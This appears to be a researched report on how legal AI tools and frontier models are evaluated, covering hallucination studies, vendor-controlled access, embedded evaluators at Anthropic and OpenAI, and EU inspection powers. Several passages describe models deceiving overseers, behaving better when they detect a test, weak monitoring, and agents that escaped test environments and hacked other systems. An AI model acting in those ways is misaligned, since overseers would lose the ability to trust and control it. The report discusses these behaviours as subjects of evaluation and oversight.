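The promises rested largely on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents, then passes them to a language model with the question, so the model can base its answer on the text instead of on its training alone. This should reduce fabrication. But the search may return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court overruled, and the model may misinterpret the documents.

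### How the academics tested the tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, assembled 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice books, and 70 concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. They registered the questions with an outside body on March 22, 2024, before running the test, so they could not later keep only the questions that the tools got wrong. (They had already tried one of the questions, and they reworded a few during the test, which made little difference to the results.)

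An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. Refusals, and correct answers that gave no source for their key points, counted as incomplete. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source for something the source didn't support. This definition covers much more than invented cases. It suits legal work because a lawyer who cites a real case for the opposite of what the court decided is also in trouble, and that mistake is harder to spot than an invented case.

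People with legal training graded every answer. To check their consistency, another grader marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the first grades, and the two sets of grades matched 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance, by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If c is the agreement expected by chance, the reported kappa of 0.77 means that (0.854 − c) / (1 − c) = 0.77, so c is about 0.37. The graders therefore agreed far more often than expected by chance, but disagreed on about one answer in seven.

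LexisNexis's terms barred programmatic access, so the researchers pasted each question into the chat window by hand. They did the same for the Thomson Reuters products. The work of entering questions and grading answers kept the sample small. With 202 questions, a hallucination rate of 33% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 6.5 percentage points. Halving that margin would have taken about 800 questions per product.

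The researchers published half of the dataset and withheld a random half so that developers could not train their models on all of it. This is only a partial safeguard, because every question had already passed through the vendors' servers.

### The product they could not get

The researchers wanted to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access. The company had sold the product to law firms but had not made it generally available for research or teaching. So the researchers tested another Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on guides and articles written by the company's lawyers. They released their first results in May 2024.

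Critics quickly objected that this was an unfair comparison with Lexis+ AI, which searches LexisNexis's full collection. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) gives the example of the researchers' question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She did not dissent, but Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had and added more false information. When Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, it corrected the mistake.

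Thomson Reuters said of Ask Practical Law AI that researching cases and statutes was "not its intended use". That was a fair objection to the comparison, but the company had also marketed the underlying database as a source of accurate answers "across all major practice areas". A better-founded complaint concerned the researchers' use of a quotation from Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, who said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawSites pointed out that Dahn was describing the product the researchers had not tested, and that he went on to discuss made-up cases and statutes, a narrower problem than the one they measured. The published paper connects the quotation to the right product.

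In *The GenAI TR/Lexis Study*, the legal technology news site Artificial Lawyer asked whether the researchers should have waited for access, though it sympathized with their decision to go ahead. Waiting would have let Thomson Reuters decide when, or whether, anyone tested its main product. Three private requests had failed, and the company granted access about a week after the results came out. The researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool between May 23 and 27.

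### What they found

The table combines the results from both rounds. The GPT-4 figures are for OpenAI's general-purpose model without a legal database, and come from *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which quotes them from the study. The last column is calculated from the other columns and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
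|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over 17% | about 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Artificial Lawyer had assumed that the Westlaw tool would do better than the product tested in its place. The Westlaw tool gave both accurate and hallucinated answers about twice as often as that product. Among complete answers, neither Thomson Reuters product was clearly more reliable than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than GPT-4, but about one in five of its complete answers still contained a false statement or a misleading citation.

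Some of the errors were basic. The Westlaw tool generated a claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by another judge. Because the citation linked to a real case, it counted as free of hallucination under LexisNexis's definition. Magesh and colleagues remarked that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that definition.

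The Westlaw tool's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. As a rough calculation, if errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, Lexis+ AI's 21% error rate at 219 words would become 1 − 0.79^(350/219), or about 31%, at 350 words. The Westlaw tool's rate was 44%, so length might explain somewhat less than half of the gap. Magesh and colleagues also found that faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI, whose most common problem was finding the wrong documents.

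### Thomson Reuters' own figure of 90%

In a reply published by Thomson Reuters in June 2024, Dahn wrote that internal testing showed the Westlaw tool to be about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". The company had tried it on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. He suggested that the academics had found more errors because their tests included types of question that customers rarely or never asked.

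Both results could be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool answers 95% of easy questions accurately and 42% of hard ones. If nine in ten customer questions are easy, it will be about 90% accurate in daily use and 42% accurate on a test made only of hard questions. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and said that their rates were not estimates of what lawyers would see in ordinary work. They were testing the vendors' claim that RAG had solved hallucination.

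But the unusual questions don't seem to have caused the low scores. The tools generally did best on the most artificial questions, those with a false premise, and were less accurate on the kinds of question that lawyers actually research. Thomson Reuters' explanation therefore works only if its customers' ordinary questions are much easier than the academics'.

Grading may account for some of the difference. Passing every answer that the academics called incomplete, including refusals, would raise their figure only from 42% to 67%. To get near 90%, Thomson Reuters' graders would also have had to pass most of the hallucinated answers, perhaps because they overlooked citations that didn't support a correct statement.

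Guha and colleagues note that outsiders can't settle the question because they don't know how Thomson Reuters built its test. They would need the test's questions and grading rules, or at least a sample of its answers that others could regrade. Only the company knows what customers usually ask. It released its 90% figure only after the academics had published a much lower one.

### Other objections

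LexisNexis complained that the researchers had never contacted it. It told LawSites that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate. In late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI, the company released a new version that it said addressed many of the problems they found. That may be true, but a score for the new version on the published questions would have been better evidence.

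Even so, LexisNexis advertised the first results, in which its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. In the same article, it told customers that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. It also mentioned that it had opened Lexis+ AI to all law faculty and students in February 2024, while law schools still could not get the Westlaw tool. That access had made Lexis+ AI easier to test, and although the results were unflattering, LexisNexis could advertise its lead over Ask Practical Law AI.

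The row may have damaged trust in academic testing too. Lambert told Lerner, a columnist at Law360, that the study "may have put a stain on academics" who do this kind of work, though he supported independent tests and suggested other university programs to run them. (LexisNexis owns Law360.)

Magesh and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only three legal products, that the answers changed during the study, especially those from Lexis+ AI, and that they did not measure how useful the tools were overall. They thought the tools could still save time as a first step in research. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé assistant, released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel released that August.

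### The Vals reports

Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, instead asked vendors for permission first. For the *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, it tested each product only on tasks its vendor had agreed to, and let vendors withdraw before publication. Several large law firms wrote more than 500 sample questions with reference answers. Vals AI also hired lawyers to do the same work without AI, and did not tell them they were part of a study.

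| Task | Lawyers | AI products | Withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1% | 64.0–75.1% | LexisNexis |
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 72.7–94.8% | LexisNexis |
| Summarizing documents | 50.3% | 58.9–77.2% | LexisNexis |
| Marking up contracts | 79.7% | 53.6–65.0% | None |
| Analyzing transcripts | 53.7% | 64.8–77.8% | None |
| Building chronologies | 80.2% | 66.9–80.2% | vLex |
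| Searching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% | Harvey |

Thomson Reuters took part with CoCounsel, which did well, averaging 79.5% over four tasks. Harvey, a start-up whose product nobody had publicly evaluated before, scored highest among the AI tools on five tasks.

LexisNexis withdrew after Vals AI had written the report. It told Artificial Lawyer (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025) that a major upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". The new assistant had come out the month before, so the explanation was reasonable, but Vals AI could still have published the scores with a version number and a date. Without them, buyers can't tell whether the scores were bad. Three of the five companies pulled out of at least one task, so the ranges in the table may well make the products on the market look better than they are.

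For this report, Vals AI used a language model to check each answer for a list of required points. Vals AI noticed that longer answers sometimes scored higher, perhaps because they were more likely to include those points. Under the Stanford scoring, longer answers tended to do worse, since a single false statement made the whole answer count as a hallucination. The same product could therefore do well in one study and badly in the other if it gave long answers. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one of the participants was its customer.

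Vals AI covered legal research in a separate study, *VLAIR* (2025), published that October. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and whether the answer was suitable to send to a client for 10%. On 200 questions, one of which Vals AI later discarded as faulty, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, while lawyers answering the same questions scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist tools, at 80%, but scored about six points lower on sources.

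The specialist tools came from three small companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and gave no reason, while vLex agreed and then withdrew, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters had written in 2024 of "a clear need for third-party evaluation". LexisNexis had earlier withdrawn from every part of the first study except legal research, and it had left that part too by the time Vals AI published it.

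Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests why big vendors stay out of independent tests. Some had complained that products change too much between testing and publication, which took three months in this case. The site considered this a fair point but noted that small vendors had the same problem. It thought famous brands also had more to lose, since finishing even one point behind a rival would be bad publicity. Without them, the study could not show whether the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools had improved since 2024.

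### Newer evidence on Westlaw and LexisNexis

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) tested both Westlaw and LexisNexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Both companies advertise tools for this kind of state-by-state survey. Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and LexisNexis's answered 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

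Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws listed in the answer key, but about half of its yes answers were wrong, so a lawyer using it would waste time checking laws that didn't exist. A larger share of the LexisNexis tool's yes answers were right, but it found only 29% of the laws, so a lawyer using it would miss most of them.

The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%, but that comparison needs caution. Westlaw limited each query to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut from its queries the background they gave the other tools, though a customer would face the same limit. The answer key, which US Labor Department lawyers had compiled, also had gaps. Afane and colleagues corrected it where it had wrongly counted STARA's answers as errors, which raised STARA's score to 92%, but they didn't do the same for the commercial tools.

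Those corrections raised STARA's score by nine points. If the commercial tools had given the same answers as STARA on every corrected question, they would also have gained nine points, reaching about 67% and 73%. They could match STARA only if the answer key had many more undiscovered errors. The result is therefore strong evidence that the commercial tools perform poorly on this task, though it doesn't show how well they answer ordinary research questions. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, worked on both this study and the one from 2024, so the two are not fully independent.

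Court cases show that errors continue but not how common they are. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters has begun to publish more scores of its own. In July 2026 it released results for a new model, Thomson, but the categories were general, such as reasoning and coding, and one included internal tests (Thomson Reuters, 2026). In its publicity, the company also quotes law professors who tried the model, though it chose which ones to quote. One had put hard corporate tax questions to Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude, and all three got them right. He preferred Thomson's answers, partly for their links to treatises.

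### Who could test legal tools

Guha and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the whole legal AI market lacks public information about performance, a condition they call "illegibility". They blame the nature of legal work as well as the vendors. Lawyers have to grade most answers by hand, which is expensive. The right answer to a question about eviction can differ between neighbouring counties and change with a new legislative session. There is no agreed way to measure the quality of a brief, since its success depends partly on the judge.

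They somewhat overstate the shortage by writing that no public benchmark exists for legal research questions, because Magesh and colleagues had released half of their own benchmark. The journal accepted their article two weeks before the second Vals report came out. Their main complaint still holds, because neither test gives a buyer current scores for the market leaders.

They then compare four groups that might do the testing, on six choices that every tester has to make.

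| Choice | Vendors | Law firms | Academics | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to test | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Which questions to include | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| How to run the test | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| What to measure | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Which products to include | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| What to disclose | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |

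Vendors have the money and skill to test their tools, but Guha and colleagues mark them as weak throughout because every choice is a chance to favour their own product. Law firms know what lawyers ask, but they compete with each other, so a firm that finds the best tool has a reason to keep quiet. Paul Weiss, for example, evaluated Harvey without publishing any results. Academics know how to run a fair test but often can't get the products or see real client questions. They also earn little credit for repeating a test on next year's version, when buyers need it. Public bodies could cover the whole market in the public interest if they had the expertise, which they mostly lack at present.

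These ratings are based on reasoning about each group's incentives rather than measurements of its behavior, and some seem too simple. Academics are rated poorly on disclosure because publishing a whole dataset risks contamination, but Magesh and colleagues avoided much of that problem by withholding half of theirs. The people who assigned the ratings also have some stake in the subject. Ho and Christopher Manning worked on the 2024 study, Manning advises AI companies, and Guha once consulted for Casetext.

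The proposal sets out three arrangements for different budgets, since no group is good at everything. With plenty of money, an independent institution would run regular tests on private questions, as a US standards agency has done for face recognition since 1994. With about a tenth as much, a consortium could divide the work. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the test, law firms would pay and help with grading, and vendors would give technical support. With about a hundredth of the largest budget, funders should concentrate on tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, because those users are the least able to test the tools themselves.

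The consortium would have the same weakness as the Vals reports, because vendors that take part by choice can leave. Guha and colleagues add that its members might delay publication so that other firms can't benefit for free. They mention regulators could make testing a condition of selling legal AI, but few current rules apply to the products themselves.

Ho suggested to Lerner that law firms use their purchasing power to demand public benchmarks. Large firms would have more leverage as a group than alone. Paul Weiss, Reed Smith and at least four other firms contributed questions to the second Vals study, and nearly all major firms use products from both market leaders that stayed out of it. The firms could refuse to renew their contracts unless these vendors take part in the next study.

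## Evaluators who test with permission or by legal power

Vals AI asked vendors for permission to test their products, and the two biggest vendors of legal research tools did not take part. Outsiders who test general-purpose language models also depend on the vendor, some much more than others. Some buy an ordinary account, others get a model before its release, and since October 2026 a few have worked inside AI companies' offices. In the European Union, officials can now demand access by law.

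| Form of access | Who pays | Who picks the tests | Who can delay or cut the results | Can a bad result cost future access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The tester | The tester | Nobody, unless the contract restricts publication | Yes, the vendor can close the account |
| Early access | Usually the tester's own funders, with free use of the model | The tester, in the time the vendor allows | Often the vendor | Yes, the vendor can refuse next time |
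| Work inside the company | Often the tester's donors, with equipment and computing from the vendor | The tester, within a scope agreed with the vendor | The vendor, by redaction | Yes, the vendor can end or not renew the arrangement |
| Legal power | The government | The government | The government, under confidentiality rules | No |

Most evaluators with special access assess safety, such as whether a model could deceive the people supervising it or help someone build a weapon. Harbour Mutual has some interest in that, but it mainly needs to know how accurately a model reads claims letters and how much it costs to process each one.

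### Buying an ordinary account

The simplest way to test a hosted closed model is to open an account and pay the normal price. The tester chooses the questions and settings, and the vendor has no right to see the report before publication. But the tester has to accept the vendor's contract, including any anti-benchmarking clause. Few vendors offer a safe harbor that clearly covers tests of quality, so the tester could lose its account over an unwelcome score.

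Artificial Analysis is a company that runs the same tests on many vendors' models and publishes the kind of results Harbour can use. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it ranked Google's Neon model third overall. As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as two of Anthropic's Claude models at about half the cost per task. Artificial Analysis sells research subscriptions and private benchmarking, and some of its customers are AI companies, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with vendors. But its rankings would lose most of their value if readers thought a vendor could buy a higher ranking.

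At least one test by Artificial Analysis required more than an ordinary account. On October 28, 2026, it put another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at the top of its ranking while Google was offering Carbon only to selected users (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Google could have kept Carbon out of the ranking by limiting access further, and most other testers had no way to repeat the test. Harbour shouldn't choose a supplier based on such a score until someone has tested the version on sale, which may use less computing power than the version in the ranking, as the released version of OpenAI's o3 did.

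### Access before release

AI companies also let some outsiders test a model before its release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory work or hack computer systems. OpenAI describes this testing as open-ended, with the outside teams using their own methods.

One of the best-known evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems. According to its September summary of a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR also ran a few tests itself, for which Anthropic gave it API access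 for ten business days and let it see the model's reasoning. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Ten business days would be plenty for Harbour's 400 letters. But METR wanted to know how well the model could do AI research, and a thorough test of that could easily take longer. Anthropic's edits are a more serious weakness, because although METR approved the final wording, readers can't see the first draft.

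The vendor can also refuse. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The refusal evidently didn't end the relationship. In a written answer of December 3, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), the minister Chris Elmore said that the institute had strong relationships with developers, "including Anthropic", and continued to test the most capable models before deployment. But he mentioned no legal power to demand a model, so another company could refuse too.

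### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a tester who receives only a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. A company's staff may use a model long before its release, and the risk then depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but testing through an API would not show whether a company's staff respond to alarms from its monitoring.

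Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives six METR staff "employee-like access", with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance. Syzov's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (2026), lists customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models among these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

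OpenAI followed in November, announcing pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary even between evaluators working with the same company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |
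| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in preset categories | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI or independent evidence must confirm what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

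Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

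The rule in Apollo Research's agreement about what employees tell evaluators could keep important information from readers. Suppose an engineer tells the evaluators that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it themselves, perhaps from a log. This protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But unless the evaluators can establish the claim themselves, readers would not learn what the engineer said.

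OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

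Goodfire's role is further from third-party evaluation. The company studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider can't treat it as an independent check.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

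METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an evaluator's conclusions can depend on access. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model taking over research and development. METR (2026) reviewed part of that report in May 2026, with access to some non-public material from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, and called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

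The next review came out on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, but METR had agreed to it under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions. They thought the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was probably low. They attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards, and they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

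The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even this fairly light review corrected a mistake that a careful reader of the public report could have made. But the public still couldn't see the examples, so they had to trust the reviewers' reading of them.

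METR got much more data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but withheld evidence became a bigger problem. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell that a lot is missing but not whether it would persuade them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

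The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) summarized METR's main finding that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, but said the missing details could help other AI developers.

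Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee. This seems right unless Anthropic has good reason to expect a leak. Even then, a confidential copy would help the committee more than the public.

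In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, had already warned against relying on evaluators' private judgment. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore read the same secret evidence differently, and outsiders couldn't tell which was right.

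Accuracy scores raise fewer of these problems. Harbour already knows the right amount for each of its 400 letters, so competent graders should nearly always agree. If Harbour announced that a model read 84% of them correctly, competitors would learn nothing about how the vendor built it. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, that it could speed up competitors' research, is therefore a very weak reason for withholding a product's accuracy.

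### Why safety findings don't show quality

A model can do well in a safety assessment because it is weak. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. By that measure a less capable model would be safer, but it might also be worse at reading claims letters. If a vendor's brochure says that independent evaluators found a model to be low-risk, Harbour should treat that only as information about danger.

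Buyers also need comparisons, which safety evaluators may deliberately avoid. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI systems used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without their developers' knowledge. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on ability or safety. This was sensible, because METR had got all four to take part and wanted to repeat the exercise. But such a report gives little help to Harbour, which has to choose one supplier.

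Safety findings can still affect a purchase. Reports of deception would matter as much as accuracy if Harbour planned to let a model pay claims by itself, but they would matter much less if the model only extracted figures for a clerk to check.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

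Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, when the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or by other means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine, so the Commission doesn't have to stay on good terms with providers to get access again.

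The same article does not require the Commission to publish results, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. Accuracy on insurance letters also has little to do with the risks the Act covers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Such an investigation might produce no performance figures, but it could affect Harbour if the Commission restricted sales of the model Harbour uses.

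The Commission also needs expertise, and some of it comes from evaluators who work with companies' consent. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, with methods for assessing loss of control. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income. Its staff learned much of what they know about testing the newest models by working with the companies, so access by consent may improve later official tests.

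### What the White House commitments require

In the United States the new commitments are voluntary. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. AI companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September. The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of keeping the promise it made in the accord.

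Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist. An auditor hired by a company also has a financial reason to keep its client. METR and Transluce avoid this incentive by taking no fees.

An auditor could confirm that a safety team exists and follows its own rules without measuring how well a model performs. The reported commitments do not require companies to publish accuracy scores or to let customers publish theirs. A company could therefore meet the commitments in full and still keep an anti-benchmarking clause in its contracts.

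### How much consent distorts the results

METR provides the strongest evidence that consent affects evaluators. In its early 2026 assessment of four companies, it let any participant withdraw without public notice until that participant had approved the use of its non-public information in the report. METR says that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this made it slow to contest redactions and sometimes led it to drop an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

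Silent withdrawal can mislead readers even if every published result is accurate. Suppose four vendors would score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a test, for an average of 75%. If the weakest withdraws, the published average rises to 80%, and a vendor with a true score of 70% appears to be the worst in the market. The other three scores are correct, so Harbour can use them to choose among those vendors. But it can't tell whether a missing vendor did badly or was never tested. If the evaluator names the vendors that withdrew, as Vals AI did, Harbour knows to ask them why.

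Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given them. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority.

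METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from the leading AI companies and no gifts from their employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but METR is still under pressure to keep its access, because it studies unreleased models and could do much less without them.

METR has nevertheless published criticism and kept its access. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access in October. This is encouraging, but the example involves only one evaluator and one company. METR is also well known enough that Anthropic would look bad if it cut METR off after a critical review. A small laboratory that published a low score would have much less protection.

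Access by consent is clearly better for safety than no access, provided that readers know the terms. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that its public report gave too favourable an impression of its monitoring. But a company could use a limited review to suggest that outsiders have checked everything, or it could choose a lenient evaluator. A government that could demand the same evidence would reduce both risks.

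Harbour has less reason to accept such compromises when judging product quality. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can measure how well it reads letters, without seeing its training data or working at the vendor's office. A test by an independent paying customer is therefore usually better evidence than one the vendor helped arrange, as long as the contract allows the test and the vendor serves testers the same model it sells to everyone else.

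## Checking from outside which model is being served

A published score helps Harbour Mutual only if the vendor serves Harbour the same model it served the tester. Serving a different or degraded model under the advertised name is called model substitution. Customers can also get worse answers because of a fault the vendor hasn't noticed. Researchers have developed statistical checks that detect many of these differences from the answers alone, but most need a trusted copy of the original model, which nobody outside the vendor has when the model is closed.

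### Why the served model can differ

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers often change a model without notice, whether for safety, to cut costs or because their equipment has changed. A change may leave the weights the same. In 2025, for example, rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok three times. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the provider adds to every user's request.

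A provider can also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, which saves memory and computation. The loss in accuracy is often small. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that compressing one large Llama model lowered its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 78.2% to 77.8%. But a much smaller Llama model fell from about 20% to 15% on a set of mathematics problems.

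The provider can also send some requests to another model, perhaps because that model is cheaper or less busy. Some providers tell their customers when they do this.

### Fallback models at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that look for risky requests, such as those about hacking. The filters pass these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Fortune (2026) reported that in Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

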